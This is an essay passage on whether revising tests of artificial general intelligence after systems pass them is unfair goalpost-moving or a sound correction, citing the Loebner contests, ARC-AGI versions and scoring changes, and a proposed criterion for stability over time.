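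Critics call it moving the goalposts when researchers present a test as a sign of general intelligence and then replace it once a system passes. If researchers do this every time, no result can count as evidence that a system is generally intelligent. Each replacement also makes it easy to forget how much passing the earlier test would once have impressed people. Someone who said that only a generally intelligent system could pass should either accept that the system is generally intelligent or admit they were wrong about the test.

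Defenders of revision reply that they are admitting exactly this. A test is only a proxy for the property, and a pass can reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of, such as the typing errors in the Loebner contests. Training models on material in the same format as the test, which probably raised scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, can also turn a good test into a poor one even if its questions stay the same. Keeping the test for consistency would then mean making claims that the score no longer supports.

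Definitions can also be made easier to meet. Ng criticizes companies that lower the bar to announce success sooner, and the $100 billion profit test replaced a demanding definition with one that required no evidence of general ability.

Aguilera Briones's criterion for stability over time helps to separate fair revisions from unfair ones. Under this criterion, people should set the threshold in advance, record changes, keep earlier results interpretable and apply new rules only to later results. ARC Prize does this fairly well. Each version of its benchmark has its own name and scores, and the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Its April 2026 change to the ARC-AGI-3 scoring rules is harder to defend because the first results were already public, although the change fixed a real flaw and slightly raised the AI systems' scores.

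The timing of an objection also helps show whether it is sincere. A critic who pointed out a loophole in the test before the result is more credible than one who finds it afterwards. The prediction check can provide evidence about who is right. If systems that pass a test of adaptability also cope well with unfamiliar jobs, the test was a reasonable proxy, and the people who dismissed it after the pass moved the goalposts. If those systems fail at such jobs, the test needed replacing.
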